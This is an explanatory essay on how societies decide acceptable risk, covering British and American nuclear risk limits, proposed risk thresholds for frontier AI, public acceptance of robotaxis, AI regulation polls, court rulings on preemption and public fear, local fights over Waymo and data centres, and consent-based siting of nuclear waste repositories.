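Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year, which is in the middle region. Over 40 years, 0.4 deaths would be expected. A new valve that halved the risk would prevent 0.2 expected deaths. If the regulator values each death prevented at £2 million, the valve is worth £400,000. The operator would have to install it if it cost £300,000, and probably even if it cost £600,000, because that is not grossly more than £400,000. If it cost £10 million, the operator could refuse.

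The United States instead set safety goals by comparing reactors with other dangers. Under the goals the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. Many in the industry had wanted 1 percent.

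| Limit | Annual risk of death (US figures approximate) |
|---|---|
| Britain: unacceptable for workers above | 1 in 1,000 |
| Britain: unacceptable for the public above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain: broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| US goal: prompt death from a reactor accident | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| US goal: cancer from a reactor | 1 in 500,000 |

Both countries used Starr's idea of comparing with existing risks. According to the consultancy Risktec, the British limit for workers is close to the risk that the most exposed groups of workers already ran. It has the same weakness as Starr's method, since those workers may have had little choice. The American figure of 0.1 percent was a judgement about how much added risk people should have to accept, and was not based on a survey or experiment.

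The public had some say in both. The NRC invited comments and held workshops. When HSE later consulted on extending its approach to other industries, it received more than 150 responses, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that none identified an area where the proposed criteria would cause difficulties. That shows acceptance among the organisations and people who responded, many of whom had a stake in the outcome, but it is weaker evidence of acceptance among everyone else.

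Neither regulator decides by the numbers alone. HSE does not apply exactly the same limits to every industry, because people arguably accept some hazards more readily than others. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that society may want control over risks that offend its sense of fairness, and mentions public reactions to major disasters and to poorly understood threats such as genetically modified organisms. In the United States, the 1986 statement was not a regulation, but it influenced later decisions about which improvements to require at existing plants. The NRC also notes that the goals do not address environmental considerations. Because the goals measure only deaths from radiation, a mass evacuation like the one at Fukushima would not count against them.

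### What a limit for frontier AI would need

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether AI could have limits of this kind. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given harm may be, from a capability threshold, which sets what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards. For example, a risk threshold might let a model raise the annual chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage by at most 0.01 percentage points. A capability threshold might be the ability to carry out such an attack without expert help.

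Capability is easier to test than risk, and AI companies already use capability thresholds. But a capability threshold doesn't reveal how much risk the company has accepted. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. If a company chooses its cyber and biological thresholds separately, it may unknowingly accept 100 times as much risk from one as from the other.

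They recommend that a company start with a risk threshold, map the steps by which a model could cause the harm, and use that map to find the capability level at which the risk would become too great. The company would mostly rely on that capability threshold in its daily decisions. They would not yet let a risk estimate alone decide a release, because the estimates are too unreliable. If experts put the annual chance of a disaster anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the company can't tell whether the risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

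Regulators can't simply copy the British and American numbers, which are meant to protect people living near a plant, for software that reaches everyone. If a model exposed each of 340 million Americans to the 1 in 10,000 risk at the top of Britain's tolerable region, it would cause 34,000 expected deaths a year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million allows 340. That level would also allow a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that killed 340,000 people, since each person's risk would still be 1 in a million. A limit for AI would therefore need to restrict the chance of large disasters separately, as Farmer's line did for reactors.

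It would also need to apply to all models together. If ten developers each stay just within the 0.01-point allowance, they may raise the chance of an attack by 0.1 points between them.

Someone must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much developers should have to spend on extra safety, and what to do when these figures are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. A company that sets its own limit has a reason to make it generous, and if the limit is strict, the company has a reason to produce a low risk estimate. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by what a model can do rather than by how much risk it poses.

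### How much safer must a driverless car be?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu put a version of the 1978 question to 499 people in Tianjin, China. They described different levels of traffic risk and asked whether each was acceptable, telling some respondents that the cars drove themselves and others that people were driving. By comparing the levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted, they calculated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about 100 times lower than at present.

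One reason for such demands may be that people overrate their own driving. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that many people would avoid automated cars unless the cars met extremely high standards, partly because they thought they drove better than average and partly because they distrusted machines. People who believe they are well above average would expect a car that only beats the average driver to drive worse than they do.

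By Waymo's own count, its cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers would have, which would roughly satisfy the lower of the two Tianjin standards. But the comparison is imprecise, because Waymo's cars drive in American cities and have not yet driven far enough to establish their death rate. Many people in those cities already pay to ride in the cars. Starr would have counted this as evidence of acceptance, though it comes only from passengers and not from the pedestrians the cars pass.

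High safety demands can delay systems that would save lives. Roads in the United States kill about 40,000 people a year. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving with a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, they would prevent about 800 of those deaths. A regulator who waited until the cars were five times as safe as human drivers would leave those 800 deaths unprevented for each year of waiting. But a series of conspicuous crashes by mediocre automated cars could turn the public against much better ones.

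### Polls on powerful models

The question in polls about general-purpose AI is vaguer, usually whether government should require safety before release. Four surveys published in 2025 represent a fair range of these polls. YouGov ran one in Britain for ControlAI, which campaigns for strict regulation. Gallup ran one in the United States with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned the third. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, both British research bodies, surveyed UK residents for the fourth.

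| Survey | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | A law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release | 87% in favour |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
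| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | 3,513 UK residents, autumn 2024 | Power for government or regulators to stop the use of an AI product that risks serious harm | 88% thought it important |

Support for regulation also seems to have grown. The share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 percent in the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes' 2022–23 survey to 72 percent in their later one.

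The results are consistent, and two of the four sponsors do not campaign for stricter laws. Gallup's poll is the most useful because its question mentioned a drawback of the rules, slower development, and most people still chose them. But few people will tell a pollster that they oppose proof of safety, and the word "safe" does not specify how much risk is acceptable. No developer can prove that a model carries no risk, and a person who favours proof before release may have in mind anything from a week of tests to a ban lasting decades.

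These polls show public support for the general idea of checks before release, but they don't establish who should do the checking, how strict it should be, or whether a missed deadline should let the developer go ahead. They also came before the Hugging Face attack and the withdrawal of Fable 5, either of which could have changed people's minds. Pollsters would learn more by describing a particular scheme, such as a 30-day review by the National Security Agency, and asking whether people would still want it if it delayed a useful medical model or let through one in five dangerous models.

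### Fear of an accident in the Supreme Court

When one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979, the other was already shut down for refuelling. The NRC kept it closed while deciding whether the plant could operate safely, and invited views on whether it should also consider psychological harm. A group of local residents, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), answered that a restart would severely damage the mental health of people nearby and the stability of their communities. The NRC declined to take evidence on these harms.

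PANE relied mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. It won in the appeals court in 1982. The judges held in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the Act covered effects on psychological health and community well-being, so the NRC had to find out whether those effects were significant.

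The Supreme Court reversed this unanimously in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983). It accepted that health includes mental health, but held that the Act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment, such as a reactor discharging warm water into a river. In PANE's case, the restart would create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive the risk, and the perception would make them ill. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a risk is, "by definition, unrealized in the physical world", and held that relying on it made the causal connection too remote for the Act to cover.

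He also objected on practical grounds that agencies would have to hire psychiatric experts for questions outside their ordinary work. They would struggle to distinguish a person made ill by fear of radiation from one made ill by losing a political argument. People who fear a new jail in their street could make the same claim. He wrote that policy objections belong in the political process. Justice William Brennan pointed out in a concurring opinion that psychological injury can still count if it comes directly from a physical change that people see, hear or smell.

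The Court decided only what one statute required, and did not forbid regulators to consider fear under another. The NRC still had to consider the risk of an accident and its consequences. Congress could write an AI licensing law that required the authority to weigh public anxiety, or one that allowed it to consider only the estimated harm. If the law did not address public anxiety and the authority refused a licence only because people were afraid, the applicant would probably sue.

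### Should acceptance count?

Public fear can be badly wrong. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people in 2013 rated private flying, handguns and skiing as much more catastrophic than people did in 1978. They suggest that recent news contributed, because an airliner had crashed at San Francisco a month before the survey and avalanches had killed several skiers in the previous 18 months. A licence should not depend on whether the application arrives after a crash. Economists have long complained that governments spend too much on rare, dramatic risks and too little on ordinary ones. Linnerooth-Bayer examines this complaint in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*. If a regulator spends $100 million to prevent one death from a feared technology when the same money could prevent 20 deaths on the roads, 19 more people die.

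People can also accept a dangerous system because they have grown used to the danger or because a company's advertising has persuaded them that it has gone away. Passengers who enjoy a smooth ride in a driverless taxi have learned almost nothing about its chance of killing someone. A regulator would be wrong to treat their enthusiasm as proof of safety, just as it would be wrong to treat fear as proof of danger.

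The argument for listening to the public is that an estimate of deaths leaves out things that matter morally. Suppose robotaxis would cut a city's road deaths from 20 a year to 15 but raise pedestrian deaths from five to eight. People who never ride in the taxis would die so that passengers could be safer. Pedestrians could accept these figures and still have grounds to object, because they didn't consent to the risk and most of the benefit goes to others.

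Trust is a further reason, because an expert's figure usually depends on information from the company. Cruise did not tell California officials that its car had dragged a woman along the street. People who distrust a developer after an episode like that may be judging the reliability of its evidence sensibly, even if they know nothing about the software.

In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2017), the philosopho Behnam Taebi, of Delft University of Technology, examines how acceptance and acceptability can differ. Nuclear waste shows why a regulator needs to consider both. A poor town may agree to store the waste because it needs the money, and people born there centuries later will bear the risk without having agreed to anything. A survey that found 80 percent of the town in favour would reveal neither problem. But a philosopher who judged the plan from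 a distance might miss what the residents care about most, so Taebi argues for using research on public opinion and ethical analysis to correct each other.

This suggests that a licensing authority should investigate public objections rather than count them. If people oppose a taxi service because they think it crashes twice as often as it does, the authority can publish the correct figure and see whether they still object. If they object because the taxis will crowd a street where children play, crash statistics are beside the point, and the authority may need to change the route. Public opinion should carry more weight when government sets the limit on acceptable risk, because engineering cannot determine how much risk people should bear for a given benefit.

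People can't give meaningful consent to terms they are not allowed to read. The White House framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in early December 2026, so even overwhelming public support for government testing would not have shown that people accepted the tests the government was using.

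## What weight do local objections carry?

People who live near a proposed robotaxi service or data centre can usually object to it, but someone else often has the power to refuse it. San Francisco tried for almost two years to limit driverless taxis on its streets, and lost before both a state regulator and a state court.

### Paid robotaxis in San Francisco

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) as well as a driving permit from the DMV. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted on requests from Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), both companies could already offer such rides free, and Cruise could charge for them at night in part of the city. A refusal would therefore have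 left the cars on the streets but given the companies less reason to add more.

The city's main evidence came from its fire department, which by August 8 had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, most of them since May (Mission Local, 2023). *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) sorts about 50 such reports by type. Cars had blocked the way to emergencies or the entrances of fire stations, driven into the middle of operations, and hit or nearly hit crews and equipment. One drove through emergency tape into a street strewn with storm-damaged electrical wires, according to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the CPUC that a stranded car could delay her crews by up to half an hour and that it was not their job "to babysit" the companies'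 vehicles (SFist, 2023). Police representatives also said the cars weren't ready.

These reports show that the problem was real, but not how often it happened per mile or per fire call. The city complained that the companies did not disclose their own counts. It acknowledged that most of the blocked streets it had documented did not involve Waymo, and that it could not tell whether Waymo's cars behaved better or had driven less.

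The city asked for limits rather than a ban. It wanted the CPUC to keep the service out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour, let fleets grow only in set steps, and give the public 30 days to review performance data before each expansion. Waymo replied that these were objections to policy, which the application procedure did not allow, and that the DMV had already approved the streets and hours. It added that cities could deal with bad driving through ordinary traffic enforcement. That argument was weak in 2023 because police had no settled way to cite a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo also had 38 letters of support, many from groups representing disabled or older people.

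CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) approved Waymo's request, relying mostly on the limits of the commission's own rules. The commission's 2020 decision on robotaxis required a complete application, a DMV permit and a plan that reasonably protected passengers. It set no minimum level of performance and no sequence of steps, so the commission treated the city's protest as an attempt to reopen a settled question. The commission agreed that unplanned stops and interference with emergency crews were hazards, but it called the city's reports "anecdotes" and found them too weak to change the result.

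The CPUC conceded that its reporting requirements might not reveal new safety problems, and it released Waymo's quarterly data to the public only in redacted form. As a result, the city had to prove a pattern from the incidents its firefighters had time to write down.

The CPUC had a better case for rejecting the city's claim that Waymo's cars had more injury crashes than average drivers. The claim seems to have rested on two crashes in an estimated 1.9 million miles, or about 105 per 100 million miles. With only two crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 13 to 380 per 100 million miles. The 2013 national average, about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, is well inside that range. Both cars also had a safety driver, and Waymo said one of them made no contact with anything.

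The commission approved both requests three to one. Mission Local reports that Genevieve Shiroma, who dissented, wanted to wait until November so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had worked as a lawyer for Cruise until 2021 and did not recuse himself.

Eleven weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The accident did not involve a fire scene, so it is little help in judging the city's evidence. In December 2023 the city asked a state appeals court to overturn Waymo's permit, according to The Robot Report, and its lawyers later argued that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). The court ruled for the CPUC on January 14, 2025. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that judges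 give the commission's findings a "strong presumption" of correctness, so the city had to show that the commission had abused its discretion, which is much harder than showing that it had chosen poorly. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the court also faulted the city's crash figure.

The state later acted on part of the complaint. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to order a company's cars out of an area. Jalopnik's *Waymo Abandons Highways Entirely After California Ban* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways in November 2026 because its cars had entered construction zones. San Francisco had requested this kind of limit on where the cars may drive but could not impose one itself. The city still lacks good data. Robotaxis stopped in its streets during a power outage in December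 2025, and its transport agency, SFMTA, wrote that the effect on emergency crews was difficult to measure.

### Which government decides

Preemption means that the law of a higher level of government displaces that of a lower one. A legislature can preempt explicitly, as Texas did in 2017 when it barred its cities from regulating driverless cars. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance when a higher government has taken over regulation of a whole subject. In California, Los Angeles wanted cities to be able to license robotaxis and set their number and location. The CPUC answered that state law gives it the authority to regulate passenger services and that it would not delegate any of that authority. Cities may still enforce traffic law and their own ordinances.

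A bill to give California's cities more control failed in 2024. According to Government Technology, the head of the industry's trade association objected that companies might have to follow different rules in adjacent cities. That is a serious problem for a taxi that crosses several city limits in an hour, and a good argument for a single set of rules. But a state could include the same protection for every fire department in those rules.

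Opponents in New York have had more success because they only have to stop a bill, whereas San Francisco had to overturn a permit. New York law bars companies from running a driverless service anywhere in the state without new permission. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to allow paid robotaxis outside New York City. Places such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and each company would have paid $1 million, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*. She withdrew the plan in February. Unions, safety campaigners and a drivers' group backed by Uber had opposed it. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, also credits Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the taxi lobby with keeping the company out of the city.

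By late September, Waymo's permit to test in New York City with a human driver had expired, and two legislators had introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright. Waymo was funding a new group to campaign for a change in the law.

New evidence about safety did little to settle the matter. In July a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the study after Waymo pointed out serious errors. The revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). That comparison is also imperfect, because Waymo's driverless record comes from other cities. Even a perfect comparison would not address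 taxi drivers' objections to losing their jobs.

Concerns about both safety and jobs have come up elsewhere. In October 2026 the Minneapolis city council voted 7 to 6 to require a human monitor in the driver's seat of every robotaxi, which Waymo called a de facto ban (CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*). The mayor vetoed the measure, and its supporters could not get the nine votes needed to override him (FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares*). Neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study of, among other things, whether the city has the authority to license robotaxis (Mass Transit's *MN*).

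In November, a Washington, D.C., council committee rejected a bill that would have allowed up to 800 robotaxis. The mayor-elect, Janeese Lewis George, said the city could not be a "guinea pig", according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. When Cambridge held a hearing on driverless cars in October, Massachusetts still did not allow them, but its legislature was considering bills that might (Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026)). Congress could override many of these decisions, for instance by passing the SELF DRIVE Act.

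### How California stopped new reactors

A state can sometimes refuse a technology even when the federal government controls its safety, provided the state's reason is something other than safety. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law left reactor safety to federal regulators alone.

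In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed with the utilities that federal law would preempt a moratorium based on fear of radiation. But Congress had left states their traditional power to decide whether they needed a power plant and what it should cost. California said its concern was economic. If a plant had nowhere to send its used fuel, its storage pools could fill up and force it to close, leaving customers to pay for replacement power. The Court accepted this reason and upheld the moratorium.

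The utilities suspected that the legislators' real concern was safety. The Court declined to investigate their motive, partly because a state that wanted no reactors could refuse them one at a time on grounds of cost anyway. Justice Harry Blackmun, in a separate opinion, would have gone further and let a state refuse reactors because it feared an accident.

The ruling preserved a real power to refuse, but it also gives objectors a reason to argue about money when they are worried about safety. Officials may spend months on a cost forecast and never consider the main objection. Congress has not reserved the safety of AI models to the federal government in this way. If it did, states might keep their powers over electricity and land, unless Congress limited those as well.

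### Objections to data centres

Residents who object to AI are most likely to find an authority that can say no when someone proposes a data centre. Data centres usually need local zoning approval and sometimes a connection to the town's water supply.

Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion in American data center projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in roughly the next three months. These totals exaggerate what opponents achieved, because a delayed project may still go ahead. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

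Some governments have temporarily stopped considering applications for data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, after a developer whose name officials would not disclose proposed a site near the city's drinking-water wells. By February 2026, legislators in at least six states, including New York and Georgia, had introduced bills for statewide pauses. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. Such a pause can stop even a project that every neighbour supports, because a data centre cannot draw grid power without a connection.

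Opponents mostly complain about electricity and water use, noise from cooling fans and generators, and higher bills. The effect on bills depends on who pays for new equipment. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on power lines for one data centre and recovers the money over 20 years, or $30 million a year before interest. If it divides that among a million customers, each pays $30 a year. If the data centre signs a contract to cover the whole cost, other customers pay nothing unless the data centre closes early. Data centres can also raise the price of electricity by competing for it. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., attributed about $9.3 billion of one year's capacity costs to existing and expected data centres.

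A refusal can change a project's local effects without stopping construction. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needed much less water.

The risks from the AI models inside a data centre depend little on where it is built. A town that turns one away avoids the noise and the demand on its water, but the developer can run the same model elsewhere, and the town's hospital is then just as exposed to a cyberattack that uses the model. Accepting the data centre adds almost no risk from the model beyond what everyone else already bears, except that the site might attract thieves or saboteurs.

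Many local refusals together could make computing power scarce and slow the development of new models. This was part of Senator Bernie Sanders's reason for calling for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. Blocking data centres would be a crude way to reduce the danger from AI, because the same buildings store hospital records and stream films, and developers could build in other countries. A zoning board is also a poor place to judge whether a model might help someone make a weapon, since its job is to decide how land is used.

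### Siting by consent

Local objections have also made it hard for governments to find places to bury nuclear waste. In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain, Nevada, over the state's objections. Nevada vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto. The state kept fighting, and the government stopped funding the project around 2010, after spending about $15 billion. In 2012 a federal commission recommended consent-based siting, in which communities volunteer and negotiate terms.

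Consent-based siting gives a community four things: full information and money to hire its own experts, the right to withdraw without penalty until an agreed point, compensation for hosting the facility, and a real power to refuse. Without the power to refuse, the other three amount to consultation, because the developer can go ahead whatever the community learns or demands.

| Place | Who had the power to refuse | Result |
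|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki, Finland | The municipal council | It voted yes in 2000, and the repository is built |
| Storuman and Malå, Sweden | Local voters, whose decision the developer agreed to respect | Both voted no in the 1990s, and the developer left |
| Östhammar, Sweden | The municipal council | It voted yes in 2020, and construction began in 2025 |
| Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, Canada | Both communities | Both agreed in 2024 to continue, but nobody has built the repository |
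| West Cumbria, England | Two borough councils and the county council | The boroughs voted to continue in 2013, but the county voted no and ended the search |

In 2009, the two finalists for Sweden's nuclear waste repository, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, agreed with the industry on about 2 billion kronor of local investment, three-quarters of which would go to the town that was not chosen. This made it easier for each town to think about safety without worrying that the other would get all the money.

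The successes are not a fair sample. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so many residents knew the industry and some worked in it. Ignace had none, which makes its agreement better evidence that the method can work elsewhere, though the project will take decades and could still fail. West Cumbria shows that the result can depend on how large an area counts as the community, since a smaller area would have produced a yes.

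### Who would consent to a model used everywhere?

No one can draw that boundary for a frontier model, because it can affect people in every country. Unanimous consent would be almost impossible to get. Even if each of 195 governments had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all agreeing would be 0.99^195, or about one in seven. A government could also refuse for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a trade dispute.

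Asking only users for consent would leave out many of the people at risk. The CPUC required Waymo to explain how each passenger would consent to or decline a driverless ride, but nobody asked pedestrians for their consent. Likewise, a person who accepts a chatbot's terms of service cannot consent for the customers of a bank that someone else uses the chatbot to attack.

A country can refuse a service on behalf of its own people. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it made changes. The order gave Italy some bargaining power over how OpenAI treated Italians, but a criminal in another country could still have used ChatGPT to write fraudulent emails to them. The right to refuse is even weaker once a developer has published a model's weights.

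A national legislature could instead consent for its citizens by passing a licensing law, much as Finland's parliament had to approve the repository after Eurajoki's vote. People in other countries would have no say. Local consent is more practical for particular uses of a model. A town can decide whether its emergency call centre should use AI to rank calls, and it can end the contract if the system fails. The people who depend on that call centre live in the town and can vote out the council that chose the system.
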